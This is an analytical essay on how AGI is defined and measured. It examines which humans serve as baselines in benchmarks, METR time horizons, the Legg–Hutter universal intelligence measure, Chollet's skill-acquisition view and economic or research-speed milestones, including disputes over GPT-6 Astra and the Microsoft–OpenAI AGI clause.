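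This is a lower standard for specialist skills. The machine at the 40th percentile of programmers, which fell short of Competent under the earlier scheme, would be far above the median of the new sample. The change makes less difference than this example suggests, because the new framework tests general faculties, such as attention and reasoning, more than professional skills. But it also tests problem solving in particular domains, where a specialist can do much better than a typical school-leaver.

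Burnell and colleagues set stricter rules for testing than Hendrycks and colleagues. The tasks should be private, so that no system has seen them in training, and an independent third party should check the tasks and the results. People and machines should get the same instructions and answer format. Burnell and colleagues think that existing benchmarks can't support such a comparison, because too many are public and their coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition has large gaps.

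They also avoid setting a pass mark for AGI. A system below the human median in any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness, and one above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many real situations. They want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even about a system at the 99th percentile in all ten, because no practical sample of people includes the full range of human ability. Their caution is reasonable, but anyone who has to decide whether a system counts as AGI must choose the percentile themselves.

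*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, from June 2026, keeps the well-educated adult as the standard and examines whether existing evidence supports a strong claim that AGI has arrived. It concludes that the systems in the 2025 study by Hendrycks and colleagues do not qualify as AGI, because the standard requires parity with that adult in all ten domains and the systems' scores were too uneven.

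### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). When reporters asked whether the model could mark AGI's arrival, he replied that "it might be about this model".

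Brockman pointed to ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness. OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His claim was limited to the benchmark. The foundation also said that Astra represented meaningful progress but that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told the same publication that the benchmark measures only one part of AGI, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

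The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that OpenAI had relied on the higher of the two scores, and noted that the company revised five of its published figures after the launch. The objection is strong if the aim is to compare the model with its competitors on the same software. It is weaker if AGI is a property of the whole system, as Burnell and colleagues hold, because the software around the model is then part of the system being tested.

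Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Huang named no tasks and no people to compare with, so Majumdar would call his claim undefined rather than false.

In *On Progress Toward AGI*, Physics Forums user gleem quotes Marcus as calling Astra pretty impressive and citing reports that it was a genuine advance. ARC Prize had observed that Astra represented the mechanics of a game as logical rules and developed its own shorthand to keep track of them. Marcus had campaigned for nearly a decade for systems that build such symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated. He was praising how Astra works, so he could consistently deny that it had reached the human level.

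#### Whose standard?

The parties were comparing Astra with different people. ARC Prize used the median of the members of the public who completed each level as first-time players. OpenAI's charter requires a machine to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a result on short games is little direct evidence of that. The benchmark was therefore the wrong evidence if Brockman had the charter's definition in mind. It was relevant if he meant that Astra could handle unfamiliar problems as well as an ordinary person, but the charter sets a different standard.

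Marcus co-wrote the definition based on a well-educated adult. Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts by turning instead to ten requirements from a bet, and thinks several of them look more like superintelligence. The charge is only partly convincing. People who bet have to agree on terms before they know the result, so Marcus is unlikely to have written the requirements in response to Astra. But someone who has endorsed two standards of very different difficulty can always use the harder one when a machine approaches the easier one. Marcus would have a better defence if he first said how Astra does on the ten domains in the definition he co-wrote.

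His more general objection also predated Astra. In February 2026, Marcus, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi published a reply to earlier claims that AGI had arrived. The blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) quotes Capraro's summary, which says that such claims replace the original requirements of robustness, generalization and reliability with success on benchmarks. He adds that doing well on benchmarks is different from handling novelty. ARC-AGI-3 tests novelty better than most benchmarks do, since its games are meant to be new to the player. It doesn't resolve the concern about reliability, because a system that handles unfamiliar games well might still be unreliable at ordinary work.

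ARC Prize, OpenAI and Marcus may all have been right by their own standards. Astra could match ordinary players at new games and still fall short of a well-educated adult in some domain, while its performance in most jobs remained untested. They would be disagreeing about Astra itself only if they were comparing it with the same people on the same tasks.

### The clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

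Microsoft and OpenAI gave the definition of AGI commercial consequences. Under the terms they announced on 28 October 2025, as Scientific American describes them, Microsoft would keep special access to OpenAI's technology and the right to use it first in products until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. A panel of experts would then have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would also have rights through 2032 to models developed after AGI.

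Under those terms, Brockman's belief alone would not have changed what Microsoft received. OpenAI would have had to make a declaration, and the panel would have had to agree. With a panel, a party that may gain from the answer can't decide the question alone. But the panel would still need a standard. If it used the charter's definition, it would have to decide which workers "humans" refers to and whether to count "most" work by jobs, hours or wages. Experts on AI have no special authority to decide such things. They could find that a system outperforms the median accountant but not the best one, and still not know which accountant the two companies had meant.

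A definition of AGI can avoid choosing which humans to compare with by using money as the standard. Hendrycks and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Aguirre gives the figure as revenue, which would be much easier to reach. Accountants could check a profit figure, but it wouldn't measure general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test", which gives an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million, has a similar weakness. Morris and colleagues consider this test narrower than OpenAI's definition and warn that a system whose only aim is profit may pursue it in harmful ways.

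### Whether to give up the term

Some researchers conclude that AGI is a bad thing to aim for. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- People who share a word assume that they share a goal.
- Vague concepts lead to experiments whose claims nobody can refute.
- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
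- Incentives or luck determine which goals the field pursues, whatever their merits.
- The promise of a general tool allows researchers to put off deciding what it is for.
- The field leaves out other disciplines and communities.

Several of these traps involve the choice of which people to compare machines with. They cite OpenAI's charter as an example of a goal shaped by incentives, because it reduces scientific and social questions to economic value. They are also wary of benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, which they think encourage researchers to chase top scores and media attention. The trap about values applies even to careful definitions. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) describes *Levels of AGI* as setting out, at least initially, only to supply a common language. But *Levels of AGI* also says that the tasks should be ones people value, and somebody has to decide whose values count.

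Conflicting definitions alone don't make the case against AGI, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't claim that they do. They note that privacy and fairness are contested too, and that disagreement about privacy can be useful because it lets the concept adapt to new circumstances. They object that researchers treat AGI as an agreed goal when it isn't one, and they want to replace it with several specific goals. If the field does need a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This would make clear whom AI is for, but it is at least as vague as AGI, and people disagree about what benefits them.

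In LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. He argues that when a term is contested or seems too vague, this is a reason to clarify how people use it, which may make the term usable or show that it isn't worth keeping. Because people define AI for at least three purposes (to build it, to study its effects and to regulate it), he does not look for a single best definition. For example, a comparison with skilled workers may suit an economist who studies jobs but be useless to a regulator worried about one dangerous ability.

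Maas argues that legal definitions need particular care because courts often read a term by its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts intended. Precise definitions can also fail. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, and officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade as ordinary computers became faster. A definition of AGI tied to a particular test score could become outdated in the same way. One tied to "humans" would last longer, but only because whoever applies it must make the difficult decision of which humans to compare with.

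Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as the goal of a whole field, while Maas defends the effort to clarify terms that people already use. One can accept both positions by giving up the goal and keeping the word for discussion, provided that whoever uses it defines it. The two sides differ mainly in how much they expect from clarification, which has had mixed results so far. The levels of AGI published by Morris and colleagues made it possible to say exactly how OpenAI's standard differs from Legg's. But when Huang announced almost three years later that AGI had arrived, he did not say which level he meant.

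## Ways to fix the standard or replace it

Huang could announce AGI without naming a level because people can use the term without saying which people or tasks they mean. A better standard would specify the people or other yardstick used to measure a machine, and would stay the same after a machine had met it. Some researchers would enlarge the comparison group to everyone alive. Others measure tasks by the hours people need for them, leave people out of the definition, or look for machines' effects on the world instead of testing their abilities. Stricter rules for reporting human baselines would improve the existing standard by showing who took a test, but researchers would still have to decide which people to test.

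### Comparing machines with everyone alive

Romero and colleagues want to express a machine's ability by how rare that ability is among all living people. Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so they estimate the results in four steps:

1. They collect test questions for which the share of people who answered correctly is public.
2. A language model rates how much each question demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. The ratings run from 0 to 5 or more and follow written guidelines from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.
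3. A language model receives the question, its answer, the success rate and a description of the people who took the test. It then estimates the share of the world population that would succeed under similar conditions.
4. A formula converts that share, p, to a level, L:

L = −log_B(p)

The base, B, is the factor by which the share of people who succeed falls from one level to the next. With B = 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that 10 percent can answer is at level 1, and one that 1 percent can answer is at level 2. The last question would be at level 6.6 with B = 2 and 1.3 with B = 32, so a level can't be interpreted without knowing the base.

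One of the questions comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Pupils had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his pace and a formula, and 19 percent got it right. Romero and colleagues ask the language model how likely "a randomly sampled human worldwide in 2025" is to answer correctly, taking account of schooling, forgetting, age and illness. Specifying the year fixes the reference population, much as Zhang and colleagues' survey fixed it as the workforce of 2019.

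#### The data and the check on the estimates

The human results come from five sources. The international school tests PISA and TIMSS supplied questions that pupils in dozens of countries had answered. Nearly 97,000 people took part in the original study of ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests, but most were students and about three quarters lived in the United States. The UK Biobank health study contributed 13 reasoning questions, which 168,415 middle-aged and older British people answered within two minutes. ReliabilityBench has results from 189 residents of the United States and Britain. The data cover children in many countries, but the adults come mostly from rich, English-speaking ones.

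To check the third step, Romero and colleagues used groups whose results they already knew. They told five language models how well one subgroup, such as younger participants or the pupils of one country, had done on a question, and asked how well the full sample had done. They used up to 27 wordings of the request. The table compares the models with a much simpler method, which assumes that the full sample did exactly as well as the subgroup.

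| Test | Models' average error, in percentage points | Simple method's average error | Models' correlation with the true rates | Simple method's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0–4.3 | 6.8 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| PISA | 8.7–11.2 | None given | 0.76–0.83 | None given |
| TIMSS | 12.1–16.4 | 12.9 | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, every model had a clearly smaller error than the simple method. On TIMSS, only two of the five had a smaller error, by less than a percentage point, and all five had a lower correlation with the true rates than the simple method. The language models therefore added almost nothing on TIMSS, where Romero and colleagues started from the results of single countries. But an estimate for the whole world has to account for differences between countries.

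When Romero and colleagues looked at the countries separately, they found two clusters. The correlation was about 0.59 in a cluster of largely Western and English-speaking countries, and about 0.02 in a cluster that includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia. They take this as evidence that the method gets worse with cultural distance from the models' training data, rather than being randomly unreliable. They may be right, but this is a problem for a scale meant to represent humanity, because most people live outside the West.

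The check is also easier than the real task, because each subgroup is part of the full sample and everyone in that sample sat the test. There are no true rates for the world population to compare with, and the models gave very different estimates. On ICAR, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the test-takers' results by 17 points on average, and Grok 3's by 34. On TIMSS, DeepSeek's differed by 9 points and those of the other four models by 43 to 45. Some difference is expected, because the world would probably do worse than the people who took the tests. But if 60 percent of pupils solve a question, a drop of 9 points means 51 percent of the world could solve it, while a drop of 44 means only 16 percent could. With B = 10, those estimates put the question at levels 0.3 and 0.8 respectively.

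#### The estimated bases

The original scales assumed that each step up makes success about ten times rarer. To test this, Romero and colleagues grouped the questions by the scale on which each was most demanding, averaged the estimated difficulty at each rated level, and fitted a straight line through the averages. If the line's slope is m, the base B is 10^m. The last column of the table, B², shows how much rarer success becomes between rated levels 1 and 3.

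| Scale | Estimated base | Factor by which success becomes rarer over two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long a competent person needs) | 32 | 1,021 |
| Attention | 17 | 295 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26 |
| Forming new concepts | 3.2 | 10 |
| Atypicality (how unusual the question is) | 3.0 | 9 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 3 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 2.6 |
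| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1.6 |

A machine at level 3 for both comprehension and attention would therefore look balanced on the original scales, though by these estimates level 3 is far rarer, relative to level 1, for attention than for comprehension. After making the scales comparable, Romero and colleagues find that current AI systems rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in their other abilities.

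The bases are rough. Each line is fitted to at most five averages, and the line for atypicality explains only 12 percent of the variation among them. The line for social cognition slopes the wrong way, as if questions with higher ratings were easier, probably because there were too few hard ones. The paper also explains the steepness of some scales by what is hard for a language model, which is odd because the estimates are of how many people would succeed.

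#### What a world standard would settle

Romero and colleagues acknowledge that including babies and people with cognitive decline makes the standard easier to meet. The size of the effect depends on the statistic. Suppose 15 percent of the world could not answer any question on a test. A machine at the median of the whole population would be at only the 41st percentile of everybody else. The effect is much smaller on the logarithmic scale, where including those people raises the level of every question by 0.07 if B is 10. Romero and colleagues also warn that populous countries such as India and China could dominate the results, and that a population of all ages and states of health keeps changing.

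It replies that the reference only fixes the units. The first metre was a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, but people can use metres to measure any length, and one scale could likewise measure pupils, surgeons and machines. This is a good answer for anyone who wants to compare results from different tests, but it leaves open which level a machine has to reach. With B = 10, the median person is at level 0.3 and the best person in a thousand is at level 3, and either could be "human level".

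The standard could also change even if people don't, because a newer language model may estimate p differently. Researchers could prevent this by publishing one set of estimates and keeping to it, but the standard would then depend on one AI system's estimates of what people can do. The choice of system can matter a great deal, as it did on TIMSS.

### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long people take over them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They first timed skilled people on each task, then had the models attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures.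 Such a curve can have this form:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR also reports a shorter 80 percent horizon. If β is 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of four hours has an 80 percent horizon of one hour.

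In 2025 the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, had a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). These times measure the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

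The measure has advantages over a test score. Most people have a sense of what a programmer can do in an afternoon, and the scale has no maximum, so researchers can add longer tasks when models master the old ones without discarding earlier results. Romero and colleagues, who prefer a scale for many abilities, still consider it a more meaningful way to compare machines with people than most benchmarks.

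#### Whose hours

The people whose times METR uses are far from typical. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work under contract, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can.

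METR usually measures a task's length by the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one contractor finishes in two hours, another in eight, and a third gives up after ten, the task counts as a four-hour task, because √(2 × 8) = 4. The failed attempt doesn't affect the result, just as people who didn't finish a level didn't affect the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3. Some tasks have no reliable times, so METR uses experts' estimates or the time its own checks of the task took.

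The contractors also don't know the project before they start each task. METR therefore thinks that its times probably overstate how long professionals would need for equivalent work in their own jobs, and it compares the contractors with new hires or freelancers. If a task takes a contractor five hours, someone who wrote the code might need only one. At that ratio, a model with a ten-hour horizon measured by the contractor's times has a two-hour horizon measured by the code author's times. Both people are expert programmers, so even "expert human level" is ambiguous.

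If people who know a project were faster than people who don't by the same ratio on every task, the choice between the two groups would not affect the doubling time, since dividing all the horizons by five leaves their growth rate unchanged. But knowing a project may save a larger share of the time on a task that takes days than on one that takes minutes, and then the choice of people would change the trend as well as the level.

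In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. He also considers the tasks unrealistic, because all can be scored automatically, none requires working with others, few involve a limited resource, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Witkin takes these points from METR's own paper and credits METR with being open about them. METR adds that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the result as a whole instead of letting a program check it. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark. That goes too far, because a model that can do a day's worth of well-specified programming has an ability that earlier models lacked. But the benchmark covers only part of what programmers do, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude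 across kinds of valuable work.

Time horizons are also an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. A model's horizon can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. METR's chart gives equal space to equal multiples of human time, so a straight line on it doesn't establish that models' underlying ability improved at a steady rate.

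#### The longest measurements

METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, to place the model's ability between them. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is near or beyond that of the longest tasks, where there is little data, and a few lucky runs can shift the estimate by many hours. David Rein, a researcher at METR, said on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

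In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To measure longer horizons directly, it would have to pay several experts to spend days on each new task. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update that added tasks estimated to take people much longer, as well as more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

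These open-ended tasks bring back an older standard, human judgment. Someone has to decide what counts as a useful evaluation before estimating how many hours it is worth, and here METR's employees decided. They are probably good judges of evaluations, but a different group might have been more lenient or stricter.

METR has already changed its yardstick several times. When METR (2026) revised its collection of tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured, and the new values generally fell within the old margins of error. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in one of METR's explanations and 3 hours in Lee's list, probably because of this revision. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake. But METR announced each change and still shows the original estimates, so readers can see how much of a difference comes from changing the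 yardstick. Readers would find that much harder when a critic switches the comparison from graduates to professors in the middle of an argument.

METR's measure also has no point at which a machine reaches human level. People can work on one project for years, and a horizon of one day or one month would be an arbitrary threshold. METR explicitly denies that an eight-hour horizon would mean that AI can automate all jobs.

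### Leaving people out of the definition

Legg and Hutter, who complained in 2006 that nobody really knew what intelligence was, also proposed a way to measure it without people. They had collected dozens of definitions and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure of universal intelligence puts this into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

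- π is the agent, which could be a program, an animal or a person.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

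An agent's score is a weighted sum of its rewards, in which simpler environments count for more. Each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

The formula does not refer to any group of people, and it scores a person like any other agent. In theory, this is the most stable standard proposed so far, because the test already includes every environment that a computer can simulate and would not need replacing as machines improved.

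Nobody can calculate the score. To be sure of having found the shortest program for an environment, researchers would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, others run for a very long time and then produce the right result, and no general method can always tell the two apart. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Researchers could test an agent on a sample of environments and estimate the rest, but critics could argue about the choice of sample as they argue about benchmarks.

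The score also depends on a reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. The same environment may need a short program on one machine and a longer one on another. If each machine can simulate the other, these lengths never differ by more than a fixed number of bits, which is the length of the translating program. But the weights depend exponentially on program length, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

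Suppose environment A needs 10 bits on the first machine and environment B needs 15, while on the second machine the lengths are reversed. One agent gets the full reward in A and nothing in B, another does the opposite, and the two do equally well everywhere else. The first agent is then more intelligent than the second when measured with the first machine, but less intelligent when measured with the second. Majumdar made a similar point about mixes of tasks. The ranking depends on the choice of reference machine, as it previously depended on the choice of reference population. Choosing a machine fixes the standard, but neither mathematics nor the facts about intelligence single out one machine as correct.

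#### Chollet's case for keeping people

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues for measuring human-like general intelligence, with tests anchored to what matters to people. The mathematical result called "no free lunch" supports the need for some anchor. Every learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, so one agent can be better than another only relative to some selection or weighting of problems. Legg and Hutter's formula supplies a weighting that favours environments that short programs can describe. This is reasonable, since simple explanations have served science well, but it doesn't guarantee that a high-scoring agent would be good at holding a conversation or running a household.

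A measure based on human tasks can no longer be called universal. Yampolskiy would say that it doesn't measure general intelligence, because human abilities cover a small part of what is possible. That is true, but it matters little if the purpose is to find out what machines can do in a world that people have arranged for themselves.

Chollet thinks that people who complain about the AI effect misunderstand it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, which suggests that they could learn many other things. A chess program's skill may come from its programmers' intelligence, or from more practice than any person could fit into a lifetime. On this view, critics were right to deny that Deep Blue was intelligent, even if they gave poor reasons. Chollet doesn't simply want to return to lists of human skills, because he thinks no single task can show that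 a machine is intelligent unless the task consists of learning a broad range of new skills.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. The measure must account for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the new tasks differ from that experience. If two systems with the same built-in knowledge reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after ten hours of play and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition, even though they would tie on a leaderboard.

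This measure depends on people through its choice of tasks and its assumptions about starting knowledge. Chollet designed ARC, the first version of ARC-AGI, to rely only on knowledge as close as possible to what people are born with. Nearly everyone shares that knowledge, so it matters less whether the test-takers are lawyers or plumbers. It still matters how many tasks a machine has to solve, and the ARC Prize Foundation has replaced the tasks twice since 2019. But Chollet's tests can be run on a machine, unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, and the argument for replacing the tasks rests on a definition he published before machines did well on any of the tests.

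### Milestones defined by effects

Another approach is to track the consequences of machine intelligence instead of testing its ability. For example, the milestone could be the first year in which the world economy grows by 30 percent. Output doubles about every 23 years at 3 percent growth, and in less than three years at 30 percent. Statisticians could tell when the milestone had been reached without deciding whether any machine matched the median adult or the best specialist.

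This standard would still depend on people, because the 3 percent used for comparison is what human workers achieved with the tools they had. Economists measure output by what customers pay, so if machines made legal advice almost free, the recorded value of legal services could fall even though people received more advice. Growth is also a late and indirect sign of ability. Laws or public distrust could keep a very capable machine out of most jobs, and a boom could have causes other than AI. The milestone is therefore more useful to a finance ministry than to someone who wants warning of what machines will soon be able to do.

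#### Two years of research in one

AI companies have begun to set milestones for automated research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's milestone as the point at which its AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which helps build still better AI.) In August 2026, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR researchers then spent 11 weeks examining the claim. Their best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though it could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI.

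A "year of progress" must refer to a particular past year, when people did more of the work with weaker tools, so the milestone compares people and machines working together now with an earlier mixture of the two. The result also depends on what counts toward the two years. If Anthropic gained one extra year of progress per year and AI supplied 80 percent of the gain, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 years of progress per year, just short of the two required. If the other causes of the gain count too, the company has reached the milestone. METR's range is too wide for the evidence to settle the matter either way.

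This standard can drift if nobody fixes the starting year. A company that doubled its pace in 2026 and then kept it constant would show no speed-up in 2027 compared with 2026, even though it would still be twice as fast as in 2025.

METR inferred Anthropic's pace from scores on well-specified tests, so this milestone also has the weaknesses of benchmarks. Outsiders can't check the calculation, because Anthropic withheld the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the evidence was proprietary and might have helped competitors speed up their own research. Even a milestone with a clearly stated reference may be useless to the public if only the company that benefits from the answer can see the data.

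#### Hours and wages

An experiment gives outsiders more to examine. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and everyone had an AI model, so it doesn't show how either group would have compared with people working alone. The measure also still depends on people, since an hour counts only while a person is actively working.

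METR has also tried using money as the unit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers produce the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tested the idea on a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

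For the human side of that comparison, METR interviewed only two of the contest's most active contributors and asked Opus 4.6 to estimate the work behind each past improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1 percent gain in speed. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, this comes to about $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. The contestants are volunteers, so there is no actual wage to use. At $75 an hour, the same gain would cost $1,200, and the agents would look about half as competitive even though their abilities were the same. METR stresses that its estimate of human cost is very uncertain.

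OpenAI also measures research tasks by how long they would take a human. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to only 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

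Data from inside companies show agents completing just under half of two-to-four-hour tasks. By METR's definition, that is a horizon of no more than a few hours, whereas METR had put Opus 4.6 at 12 hours months earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such data show benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. He is probably right that the messiness of real work explains much of the gap, since METR also finds that agents do worse on messy tasks.

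But the two sets of hours may come from people who aren't comparable. METR timed contractors who were new to each project. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code, and they work five times as fast as a contractor, a three-hour task at OpenAI would count as a fifteen-hour task at METR. Most of the apparent gap would then come from the choice of humans. Testing this would require timing both groups on the same tasks.
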